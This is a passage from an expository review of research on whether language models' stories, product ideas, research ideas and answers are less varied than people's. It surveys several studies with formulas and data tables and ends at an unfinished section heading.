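Part of Thennal D K and Hatzel's data avoids this problem because it never compares a model with itself. When the reference was one model's story, people judged a different model's story closer to it than a person's story in 91.1 percent of cases. When the reference was a person's story, they judged a model's story closer than another person's in 72.7 percent of cases, and the figure for automated judgments was 69.2 percent. The similarity therefore extends beyond stories by the same model. The results suggest that stories by two different models are typically closest, those by a model and a person are further apart, and those by two people are furthest apart. However,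 judgments of which story is closer do not strictly measure distances, and models from different companies may learn from much of the same text, so they are not as independent as two strangers.

Li and colleagues compared only the model's five continuations of the same opening with one another. After preference training, these varied in style 37 to 43 percent as much as the pretrained model's did, which shows that post-training makes the model repeat itself more. But this compares the model with an earlier version of itself. None of these studies collected several stories by one person for the same prompt, so they don't show whether a model repeats itself more than an individual writer would.

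## Product and research ideas from language models

Two stories can match in theme, events or style without matching in the others, so it is hard to say when they are the same. Ideas are shorter and easier to break into parts. Terwiesch and colleagues define a product idea as a new match between a need and a solution. In one of their examples, a student noted that people want to wear high heels to formal events but struggle to walk far in them, and proposed a shoe whose heel folds down or comes off. Research ideas have a similar structure. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) splits each one into a motivation, which explains why current knowledge falls short, and a method for addressing the gap.

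Language models' product and research ideas can individually be as good as people's, or better, and still cover a narrower range.

### The best idea in a pool

A company looking for a new product can easily discard bad ideas, so the average idea matters less than the best one. Terwiesch and colleagues, drawing on earlier research into innovation contests, name three things that improve the best idea: more ideas, a higher average quality, and a wider spread of quality. Ideas with similar content can still vary widely in quality, as a hundred designs for a desk organizer could range from terrible to excellent.

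Variety of content matters because similar ideas tend to succeed or fail together. If students turn out not to want desk organizers, all hundred designs fail. A simple model makes this precise. Let the quality of idea $i$ be

$$q_i=\mu+\sigma\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z+\sqrt{1-r}\,\varepsilon_i\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ is the spread, $Z$ is luck that the whole pool shares and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck specific to one idea, both with a standard normal distribution. The correlation between the qualities of any two ideas is then $r$. Shared luck moves every idea by the same amount, so it cannot help one stand out, and the expected quality of the best of $n$ ideas is

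$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_i q_i\bigr]=\mu+\sigma\sqrt{1-r}\;m_n$$

Here $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal draws, about 2.5 for 100 ideas and 3.2 for 1,000.

Suppose that human ideas average 40 points and are independent of one another, that a model's ideas average 46, and that the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 8 in both pools. The best of 100 human ideas has an expected score of about 60. The best of 100 model ideas has an expected score of about 66 if they are also independent, but only about 60 if the correlation $r$ between their scores is 0.5, which cancels the advantage of the higher average. This correlation differs from the similarity of the texts, since two products with similar descriptions can sell very differently.

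An idea can also lose value because other people have it too. Azad and Baten model this loss as

$$C=\gamma\left(1-e^{-X\Delta}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the value of being distinctive, $X$ is the number of other people using the same model, and $\Delta$ is how much more the model's outputs overlap than people's do. If $\Delta$ is 0.05, a user loses 39 percent of $\gamma$ when 10 others use the model and 99 percent when 100 do. A model could therefore improve each person's idea and still leave everyone worse off. The formula treats an average overlap score as the chance that two ideas collide, and Azad and Baten note that other cost functions are possible, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

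### Student ideas and GPT-4's ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues took their human ideas from a course in which 50 MBA students proposed physical products for college students, priced at $50 or less. The researchers drew 200 ideas at random from several hundred. In May 2023 they collected 200 more from GPT-4, half with the students' prompt and half with six well-rated student ideas added as examples. GPT-4 wrote ten ideas at a time. To get a large pool, the researchers gave it summaries of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. The students had worked independently, so this procedure should, if anything, have favored variety in GPT-4's pool.

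About 20 college-age Americans rated each idea on a five-point scale from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase". The researchers converted the answers to a score between 0 and 100 percent. Student ideas averaged 40.4 percent, compared with 46.4 percent for GPT-4's ideas from the plain prompt and 49.3 percent for its ideas from the prompt with examples. GPT-4 generated 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas, so its ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top 10 percent.

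These percentages do not forecast sales. Another standard weighting of the same answers puts the three averages at 7.6, 9.4 and 10.5 percent. The averages also depend on who rates the ideas, or on what else the raters see. When a second panel rated the same 200 student ideas alongside reworded versions, the originals averaged 55.6 percent. The ranking within the first panel is more reliable evidence than any of the averages. The second panel also showed that better writing does not explain GPT-4's advantage, since rewriting the student ideas in GPT-4's style raised purchase intent by a statistically insignificant 0.9 percentage points.

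Students' ideas scored higher on novelty, averaging 40.6 percent, compared with 36.7 and 36.1 percent for the two GPT-4 pools. Raters judged novelty by comparing each idea with other products they had seen. The researchers then split all 400 ideas at the median of each rating.

| Purchase intent | Novelty | Student ideas | GPT-4 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 48 | 48 |
| High | Low | 30 | 74 |
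| Low | High | 69 | 34 |
| Low | Low | 53 | 44 |

GPT-4's lead in purchase intent comes from familiar products that people say they would buy. By this count, GPT-4 and humans did equally well at producing ideas that were both appealing and new.

The difference in variety was much larger than the difference in novelty. The average cosine similarity between two ideas was 0.221 for the students, 0.414 for GPT-4 with the plain prompt and 0.428 with the examples. Most of this gap remained when a model rewrote all the ideas in one style, so the gap mainly reflects content. Adding good examples made GPT-4's ideas slightly better and slightly less varied. The spread of purchase intent, however, was about the same in all three pools.

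A narrow set of ideas is a drawback only if it leaves out valuable ones. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how far each student idea lay from the nearest GPT-4 idea and found that the more distant ones tended to appeal less to buyers. Each additional 0.1 of cosine distance was associated with a fall of 2.9 percentage points in purchase intent, while novelty showed no clear relation to distance. On average, then, the ideas GPT-4 missed were less attractive. But distance accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in purchase intent, so an exceptional idea could still lie far from anything GPT-4 produced. Buyers may also underrate unfamiliar products described in only a paragraph.

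### Other tasks and other datasets

Terwiesch and colleagues reanalyzed data from three earlier studies along with their own to see whether the loss of variety was limited to student products. Boussioux and colleagues collected problems and solutions for a circular economy, in which materials are reused. Hubert and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 to imagine the consequences of unusual events. Stevenson and colleagues asked Dutch students and GPT-3 for alternative uses of objects. The circular-economy data count as two datasets and include six ways of prompting GPT-4, so the table gives ranges for them.

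| Task | Model | Similarity, people | Similarity, model | Effect size ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products for students | GPT-4 | 0.221 | 0.414 to 0.428 | 4.2 to 4.4 |
| Circular economy, problems | GPT-4 | 0.254 | 0.448 to 0.642 | 2.6 to 5.2 |
| Circular economy, solutions | GPT-4 | 0.382 | 0.559 to 0.678 | 3.2 to 5.5 |
| Consequences | GPT-4 | 0.112 | 0.270 | 3.9 |
| Alternative uses | GPT-3 | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.4 |

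The model's ideas were more alike in every comparison, and two other measures, similarity to the centroid and minimum spanning tree length, gave the same result. The effect size $d$, which runs from 0.380 to 5.538, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In most research a value of 0.8 counts as large, but values above 4 are less extraordinary here than they look because each data point is one idea's average similarity to all the others in its pool. This averaging removes most of the variation between data points, which makes the standard deviation small and $d$ large, so the raw similarities are easier to interpret.

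The gap between GPT-3 and the students in alternative uses is small partly because of how it was measured. GPT-3's average similarity was close to the students', but the mean link in its spanning tree was much shorter (0.230 against 0.371), so its uses ranged nearly as widely as theirs but included many more near-duplicates. The task and the model both differ from those in the other rows, so it is unclear from the data which of them accounts for the smaller gap.

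All five comparisons use GPT-3 or GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Terwiesch and colleagues also tested later models, released up to February 2025. Nearly all of them produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, but none matched the students. Azad and Baten compared slogans for a smartphone from somewhat newer systems with 659 slogans from 95 people. The slogans from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all less varied than the human ones, both by embeddings and by a measure of repeated phrasing.

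### Newer models and fitness products

The most direct evidence on newer models and product ideas comes from *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026). The researchers asked each of 99 people for ten fitness product ideas, one idea at a time, and did the same in 99 separate sessions with each model. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, which they accessed in August 2026.

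They avoided embeddings as their main measure because people word the same idea in many ways, while a model often describes different ideas in similar words. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, whereas a model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and an app. Instead, they had GPT-4o sort each idea by fitness goal (nine categories), psychological need (nine) and product form (ten), which allows 810 combinations. A portable dumbbell set for vacations, for example, combines strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

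This design also separates variety between sessions from variety within a session, which most studies mix. Comparing the first ideas from different sessions shows whether sessions start in different places. The rate at which a session adds new categories over its ten ideas shows how much those ideas repeat.

| Source | Combinations in the whole pool | Categories among ten first ideas | New categories per added idea |
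|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.3 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 8.7 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 9.1 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68 | 4.2 | 0.99 |

Within a session, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol added categories about as fast as a person did, and Gemini was a little slower. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from different sessions starting in similar ways. On this task, running a model 99 times is like interviewing one moderately inventive person 99 times, so it is a poor substitute for asking many people.

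The two newer models produced narrower pools of ideas than GPT-4o, which seems to contradict Terwiesch and colleagues' finding that variety improved over time. The studies' designs may explain some of the difference. Terwiesch and colleagues drew their ideas from 20 long batches of 100 per model, so much of the variety they measured could arise within a batch. Deng and colleagues used 99 short sessions, which makes it easier to see when sessions start from the same ideas. The two studies also tested different models, so there is no clear trend across generations.

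The same study gives the best evidence that a current model can match human variety. Deng and colleagues gave each session a different persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, and had the model list short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different, and then write full ideas. The pools then covered 264 combinations for GPT-4o, 274 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 263 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 208 for humans. The researchers also gave the listing and revising steps to a new group of people, but their ideas were no more varied, so the gap is not simply due to the models having better instructions.

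The result depends partly on the measure. The people's pool was still the most varied when measured by similarity to the centroid. A combination that appears once in 990 ideas adds as much to a count of combinations as a common one does, so a long tail of rare products raises the count. The personas also add variety from outside the model, because someone has to supply 99 different descriptions. Even so, the experiment shows that these models can produce a wider pool of ideas than they do from a plain prompt.

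### Research ideas from the same prior papers

*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites work arguing that researchers should judge diversity by a task's purpose, not only by differences in words or embeddings. For a scientific field, it matters whether people keep asking the same kind of question and answering it in the same kind of way, even when their topics differ, and Chen and colleagues measured this.

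The researchers began with 11,683 published papers, 5,994 from three machine-learning conferences and 5,689 from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and rewrote it as a motivation and a method. They then identified the earlier papers that had most directly shaped the idea, six on average. Nine models each received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed one new idea, so every published idea has nine counterparts from the same starting material.

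Chen and colleagues built a taxonomy to compare kinds of ideas across subjects. They based it on research agencies' guidance for applicants and refined it on 150 papers. It has seven categories of motivation and seven of method. Any motivation can go with any method, so entries in the same row below are not paired.

| Why the study is needed | What the study does |
|---|---|
| Findings conflict or puzzle | Combines or reconciles separate lines of work |
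| An explanation is missing | Extends earlier work to broader conditions |
| Earlier work assumes too much | Makes a method more reliable |
| Measurements or evidence are missing | Derives a theory or formal model |
| Separate literatures or methods need connecting | Measures or maps a phenomenon |
| Existing approaches are unreliable or risky | Builds a tool, material or system |
| Cost, data or time limits progress | Optimizes or searches for a solution |

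For example, if several of the given papers were about shrinking neural networks and several were about detecting bias, a proposal to combine the two would have a connecting motivation, while a proposal to replace the one step in the shrinking method that causes errors would not.

Connecting motivations account for 12.1 percent of the published ideas and between 47.1 and 64.2 percent of each model's ideas. Methods that combine earlier work make up 5.1 percent of the published ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 percent of the models'. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34 percent of one-sentence summaries of two models' ideas and in about 2 percent of summaries of people's ideas. For "replace", the shares were 1 percent and 9 percent.

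Chen and colleagues report normalized entropy, which is the entropy of the category shares divided by its maximum, $\ln 7$. A normalized entropy of $h$ corresponds to an effective number of $7^h$ equally common categories. The table gives their figures as effective numbers, along with the share of connecting motivations in each of the two groups of papers.

| Source | Effective number of motivations | Effective number of methods | Connecting, machine learning | Connecting, *Nature Communications* |
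|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 6.1 | 6.0 | 14.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 5.5 | 58.8% | 34.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 58.7% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.8 | 5.2 | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 73.8% | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.5 | 5.0 | 71.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 4.3 | 70.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.2 | 4.1 | 78.4% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.0 | 4.9 | 71.9% | 54.2% |
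| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9 | 4.2 | 82.3% | 45.2% |

The models differ from people most in why they propose a study, and less in what the study would do. The gap is much wider in machine learning, where the effective number of motivations is 6.4 for the papers and 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For *Nature Communications* alone, the numbers are 5.0 and 4.1.

The narrowness is not explained by the quality of individual proposals. The labeling model also scored how precisely each proposal identified the obstacle it addressed and how generic it was. Most models did worse than the published papers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals were slightly more precise and less generic than the papers. Nearly half of them still had a connecting motivation.

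### Longer reasoning

Some models can write out intermediate reasoning before answering. When Chen and colleagues turned this mode on for two models, both produced a narrower range of ideas. The share of connecting motivations rose from 49.7 to 71.1 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2 to 59.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The effective number of motivations fell from 3.6 to 2.5 for Qwen and from 3.8 to 3.3 for DeepSeek. For *Nature Communications* papers, however, both models' methods became slightly more evenly spread. Two models, one of them small, are too few to support a general rule about reasoning.

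This result is compatible with the gains Deng and colleagues got by having a model list and revise its ideas. They told the model to make ten ideas differ from one another, whereas Chen and colleagues asked for one coherent idea per session. Reasoning longer about a single answer doesn't require a model to avoid what it would propose in other sessions.

### Published papers as a human reference

The instructions may have produced some of the connecting ideas. They described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature" and asked for a motivation that would "synthesize the research gap". Chen and colleagues reran two models with neutral wording. The share of connecting motivations fell from 49.7 to 44.9 percent for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52.2 to 54.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the original wording was not the main cause. But the neutral prompt still supplied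 several papers and asked for one idea based only on them. Connecting the papers is an obvious response to that request, which the published authors were not given.

The authors also had far more to draw on than six abstracts, including failed experiments, colleagues, equipment and years of reading. A researcher who has seen a method fail is well placed to propose replacing the part that failed, which an abstract seldom mentions. On a sample of 1,000 papers, Chen and colleagues had two models read the full text of the earlier papers, summarize them and work from those summaries. Connecting motivations rose from 456 to 551 ideas for one model and from 489 to 521 for the other. More detail about the same papers evidently does not remove the habit, but the models still lacked what the authors had learned outside those papers.

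Publication also filters research ideas, much as editors filter stories. Every human idea had gone through months of work, during which the authors could change or abandon their original plan, and had then been accepted by reviewers at a selective venue. If reviewers tend to reject proposals that merely combine two existing methods, published papers will contain fewer of them than researchers' notebooks do. The extraction step may add to the contrast because it focused on what was innovative about each paper and how it departed from earlier work. The 12.1 percent therefore describes published research, and the rate among people's first ideas could be considerably higher. The product studies have less of this problem because their human ideas were unfiltered suggestions from students and survey participants.

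GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models tested, assigned the labels. Two of the researchers checked 150 of its annotations. Their agreement with the model was 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high, but they saw the model's labels before judging them, which tends to raise agreement, and they had used the same 150 papers to refine the categories. Moderate labeling errors could shift the percentages by several points but would be unlikely to turn 12 percent into 47 percent.

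Embeddings give some evidence, independent of the labels, that the models' ideas were closer to each other than to the published idea. When Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked from the same earlier papers, their ideas had an average cosine similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.72 between Qwen's idea and the published one and 0.78 between DeepSeek's and the published one. A language model had rewritten the published ideas in the same format, so differences in style probably explain less of this gap than they would for unedited human text.

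## Whether different models give the same answers

When Chen and colleagues gave models from two companies the same earlier papers, the models' research ideas were more similar to each other than to the idea that people had published. Such agreement between models is different from one model repeating itself. For example, if ten models each had their own metaphor for time and repeated it in every session, a person who asked all ten would still get ten different metaphors.

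Let $W$ be the chance that two answers from one model share an idea, and $B$ the chance that two answers from different models do. If someone picks one of $M$ models at random for each answer, the chance that two answers share an idea is

$$A_M=\frac{1}{M}\,W+\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)B$$

As $M$ grows, repetition within each model matters less and the result approaches $B$. With ten models and $W=0.8$, two answers share an idea 17 percent of the time if $B$ is 0.1, so using several models helps a great deal. If $B$ is 0.7, they share one 71 percent of the time, hardly better than asking a single model repeatedly. The same formula holds for average similarity scores.

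### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known evidence that $B$ is high comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025, as KQED reported. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended queries that people had sent to chatbots and tested models on 100 of them. Each model answered each query 50 times. The researchers ran more than 70 models, and the main text covers 25 of them.

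A single model's answers to the same query were often very similar, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Some of the overlap was verbatim, and in one case two models gave identical answers.

The researchers also pooled all 1,250 answers to each query, picked out the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. If each model's answers were unlike those of the others, all 50 could come from a single model. On average they came from about eight models, and for some queries from more than ten.

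The study's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers plotted the answers of 25 models and reported two primary clusters, a dominant one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. They warn that developers who train new models on the output of several existing ones to get varied data may get much less variety than they expect.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

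Whether a score of 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* compares it with the similarity of answers to different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median of about 0.11 for such pairs, and only about one pair in 2,000 reached 0.8. But such a pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a prediction of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same prompt will score far higher than that pair even if they share no ideas.

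Schaeffer and colleagues therefore built a stricter comparison from pairs of answers that give different ideas for the same prompt, such as a river and a thief. They used the original answers of 43 models, shared by the Hivemind researchers. For 50 prompts, they separated the ideas by clustering the embeddings, which gave the median of 0.72 reported earlier. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 label the core idea of each answer, which gave the median of 0.70.

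| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Any two answers from one model | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a test in *Artificial Hivemind* that used a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high. A score above 0.8 does not show that two answers share an idea, since up to a third of pairs with different ideas also score that high. But pairs from one model do so two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this remaining effect as real, though smaller than the original comparison suggested.

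The remaining effect is better evidence of repetition within a model than of agreement between models. Both texts in each last-row pair were written by the same model, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models, so most of them combine texts from two models. Each model's habits of phrasing could therefore explain some of the gap. For pairs of different models, the reported averages start at 0.71, about the same as for two different ideas, but the most similar pairs of models reach 0.82, which is clearly higher. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and models.

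The stricter comparison may also hide some convergence. It pairs only model answers, so a writing style shared by all models would raise the similarity score even for answers with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for an effect of style in answers to different prompts and found almost none, with a similarity of 0.111 within models and 0.109 between them. Style could still matter when answers are on the same topic, and they note that only human answers could settle this.

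It is also hard to say whether eight models is a high count without a human comparison, which would need 25 people who each answered the same query 50 times. If the models were so alike that authorship made no difference, 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would include about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing.

### One dominant metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and added eleven other topics, such as love, silence and travel. They dispute that the answers form two clusters. The original plot reduced high-dimensional embeddings to two dimensions, and plots of this kind captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in the new data. Even so, the new plot for time showed about six groups. Three clustering algorithms run on the full embeddings found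 between 4 and 52 clusters, depending on the topic and settings. These results rule out two tight clusters, but the range is so wide that the number of clusters is a poor guide to the number of ideas.

Labels based on the text itself are more informative. Of the 750 new answers about time, 80.5 percent compare it to a river, 18.4 percent to a sculptor, 16.4 percent to a pickpocket and 13.6 percent to a weaver. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because 132 answers, mostly from five of the models, list several metaphors. Among answers that give only one metaphor, the river's share is 85.1 percent. The river is more common still in the original data, where 90.2 percent of 2,150 answers from the 43 older models contain a river, 4.5 percent a thief and 3.3 percent weaving, so the weaver was not the second most common metaphor.

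This correction to the description of the answers makes them look more uniform, since a pool in which 90 percent of answers share one idea is less varied than a pool split evenly between two. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute the concentration, but they object that a long tail of rarer metaphors already appears without special instructions, which affects whether better prompts could bring out more variety.

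The share of answers that mention a river is also the clearest evidence in either paper that different models agree, because it doesn't depend on a similarity threshold. Each of the 43 models contributed 50 answers, so at most four models could have produced no river answers. Two answers drawn at random would both mention a river about 81 percent of the time, and nearly all such pairs would come from different models.

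However, time is an unusually strong example. Of the twelve topics, it had the most repetition within models and the third most when the researchers pooled all the models' answers. On average, each topic's most common idea accounted for 48 percent of the answers that the labeling model could classify. That is substantial agreement among 15 models, but far less than for time alone.

The October 2026 version of *Artificial Hivemind* still names the river and the weaver as the main metaphors. In the discussion of limitations, the researchers acknowledge that this contrast may oversimplify creative expression and that embeddings may miss some of the variation. They do not cite the critique.

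### A metaphor that people favor too

The river's dominance as a metaphor for time may simply reflect human habits. The metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus, and linguists have described motion as a basic way people talk about time. People who complete the phrase "as busy as a" also give many identical answers, so identical answers from models don't necessarily mean that models are less varied than people. *Artificial Hivemind* calls the river a Western-centric metaphor and warns that it may crowd out other traditions. That could happen even if the models reproduce their training text faithfully, if that text is mostly Western.

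Models could also agree often because each always gives the most common human answer. Such a model's answer would be a good guess at what any one person might write, but its answers would lack the variety of a group's. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how often models agree with people as well as with each other. Suppose 40 percent of people choose a river as their metaphor and 10 percent choose each of six others. The table shows how often two answers would match.

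| What every model does | Two models | A model and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples answers as often as people give them | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Always gives the most common human answer | 100% | 40% | 22% |
| Always gives the same less common answer | 100% | 10% | 22% |

Neither research team in the time experiments collected usable human answers to this prompt, so the river result alone cannot show how closely the models match people. They match closely if nine in ten people would also write about a river, but greatly exaggerate a human preference if only four in ten would.

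### Different models and different people

In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2026) gave standard creativity tests to models and people, and found that models' answers resembled other models' answers far more than people's resembled other people's. According to an earlier version, *We're Different, We're the Same*, they tested 102 people and 22 models. The main comparison uses only seven models from different developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B, so that closely related models do not inflate the similarity.

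In the first test, participants list unusual uses for everyday objects. In the second, they free-associate from one word to the next. In the third, they name words as unrelated to each other as possible. The table shows the study's cosine distances converted to similarities.

| Test | Similarity, models | Similarity, people | Originality, models | Originality, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.541 | 0.262 | 0.711 | 0.696 |
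| Free association | 0.466 | 0.165 | 0.603 | 0.637 |
| Unrelated words | 0.335 | 0.181 | 0.801 | 0.753 |

Models agreed more than people on all three tests, even though two of the tests reward unusual or distant answers. Models and people scored about equally well for individual originality, so weaker performance alone does not explain the agreement. The similarities are lower than those in *Artificial Hivemind* partly because the studies used different embedding models and tasks, so the useful comparison is between the columns. A model can follow the instruction to name unrelated words and still choose the same ones as other models. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, cite later research on this test in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90 percent of models' lists.

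Phrasing explains some of the gap. Models shared more words with one another than people did, and their first answers to the unusual-uses test were longer than people's. The researchers reworded the prompt to bring the lengths closer, which made little difference. When they kept only single-word uses, the similarity was 0.292 for models and 0.150 for people. This gap is about half the size of the earlier one, so phrasing and length may account for a good part of the original difference. But the models' answers were still more alike than people's, even though single words leave little room for differences in style.

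Having the same developer does not appear to explain the similarity either. On the unusual-uses test, five Llama models were about as similar to each other as the seven unrelated models were, with average distances of 0.441 and 0.445, though the sample was too small to detect a modest difference.

Results for ordinary requests are similar. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* compares answers from 23 open models with answers from human volunteers on 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, with about three human answers per prompt. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. By the formula at the start of this section, spreading requests over ten models would give an average of about 0.76. Using ten models instead of one would therefore close about half of the gap in similarity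 between one model and a group of people, and adding more models would close little more of it.

Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave more similar answers than people did. The other eight all involved very small models that often wrote incoherently in languages other than English. Basque was the only language in which people agreed more than models did.

The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect their similarity. When the researchers cut all answers to 500 characters, the gap between one model and a group of people stayed almost the same, but they did not repeat this check for different models. The study also leaves out closed commercial models, but it addresses the main weakness of the original Hivemind study by comparing different models with different people on the same prompts.

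Combining models has similar limits on much simpler tasks. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* compares 34 models with 106 people on a verbal fluency task, in which participants name as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. Even when answers from several models were pooled, they varied less than the human answers, probably because the models' vocabularies overlapped so much.

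### Similar content in different words

People who use several chatbots may find it surprising that they agree so much, because their answers often look different. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured 25 features of answers from 18 models, including meaning, wording, sentence structure, length and formatting. They summarize agreement between models as

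$$N=\frac{r-b}{r-w}$$

Here $w$ is the average distance between two answers from one model to the same prompt, $b$ is the same for two different models, and $r$ is the average distance between answers drawn from all prompts and models. $N$ is 1 when answers from different models are as alike as answers from the same model, and 0 when they are no more alike than random pairs. $N$ was 0.91 for embeddings, 0.34 for a measure of shared word sequences and 0.12 for how answers open. The researchers conclude that different models' answers are similar in content but differ in wording.

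The value for embeddings is less striking than it looks because the random pairs mostly consist of answers to different prompts, the same weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues identified in the original study's formula. The average distance was 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 for answers from different models and 0.101 for answers from the same model. Most of the drop from 0.895 comes from comparing answers to the same prompt, which pushes $N$ toward 1. Answers from different models were on average about 74 percent farther apart than answers from the same model.

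Human ratings also give reason for caution about embedding similarity. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers, and embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning and 0.14 with their ratings of similarity in form. A method that matches answers sentence by sentence did better on meaning, at 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it an overall similarity of two out of five. $N$ falls from 0.91 to 0.81 under the sentence-based method. The models therefore probably do agree on content, but less than embeddings suggest, and differences in layout and tone can make the agreement hard for a user to notice.

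### Newer models

Patel and colleagues tested whether models have become more alike over time. They gave the unusual-uses test and the 100 Hivemind queries to 68 models, released by 12 providers between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared models from different providers released at around the same time. The average cosine distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the Hivemind queries.

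Both trends kept the same direction when the researchers repeatedly changed which model represented each provider. But they embedded each model's whole list of uses as a single text and did not control for length, so a shift toward a common format could explain part of the larger drop. They also collected no human answers, so it is unclear whether the models moved toward or away from people's answers.

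Qiu and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in five families of open models released from 2024 to 2026. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 features that changed significantly, but different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The two studies are compatible because models in both became more alike in overall meaning, as measured by embeddings. The models in Qiu and colleagues' data diverged in wording, finer details of content, and habits such as how they open an answer.

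Unlike the time experiments, *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares models with people, using a reading task. The researchers used data from Glasp, the highlighting company where they work. They had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web articles by importance, then compared the top fifth of each ranking (14 sentences in a typical article of 70) with the sentences readers had highlighted. Readers and models both tend to pick sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that these tendencies alone would produce.

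| Pair | Shared choices beyond that overlap, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.6 |
| A reader and the best-matching model | 0.7 |
| Two models, median pair | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 2.8 |

Only four of the 18 models agreed with readers more than another reader would, and none by more than sampling error. Most models therefore agreed with each other on sentences that readers did not especially favor, as in the last row of the invented metaphor example. The best models, though, may be close to choosing what the typical reader would, because even someone who knew the readers' collective favorites would share only about 0.8 extra choices with an individual reader.

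The comparison is not entirely even. Every model had the same instruction to rank sentences by importance, while readers highlighted for their own purposes, and people with different purposes will agree less. The researchers also used the models' top choices but selected at random from everything the readers had marked. When they selected at random from the models' choices too, the gap in agreement between the GPT-5.4 and Claude pair and the readers halved.

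Larger and newer models agreed with one another more, but the data cannot separate the effect of size from that of release date. The smallest models agreed with one another about as much as readers did. Pairs of models from 2024 agreed 1.4 times as much as pairs of readers, and pairs from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much. Models' agreement with readers grew almost as fast over the same period, but it leveled off at about the level of agreement between two readers.

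## Whether people who write with a model become more alike

Even if every model gives similar answers, the people who use them may still write different texts. Someone who asks for a metaphor for time and gets a river can ask again, change the river to a glacier or ignore the suggestion. Convergence across users means that texts by people who write with a model are more like each other than texts by people who write without one. It depends on both how often the suggestions repeat and what people do with them.

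A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each writer keeps the model's idea with probability $u$ and otherwise uses their own. Let $W$ be the chance that two of the model's ideas match and $H$ the chance that any other pair of ideas does. The chance that two writers end up with the same idea is

$$S=u^2W+(1-u^2)H$$

With $W=0.7$ and $H=0.1$, two writers share an idea 70 percent of the time if everyone keeps the model's idea, 25 percent if half of them do and about 12 percent if a fifth do. The rate of shared ideas therefore falls faster than the proportion of writers who keep the model's idea. But choice can also reduce variety. If a model offers five ideas and most people like the same one, the ideas they keep will match more often than the ideas it offered.

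### Story ideas from GPT-4

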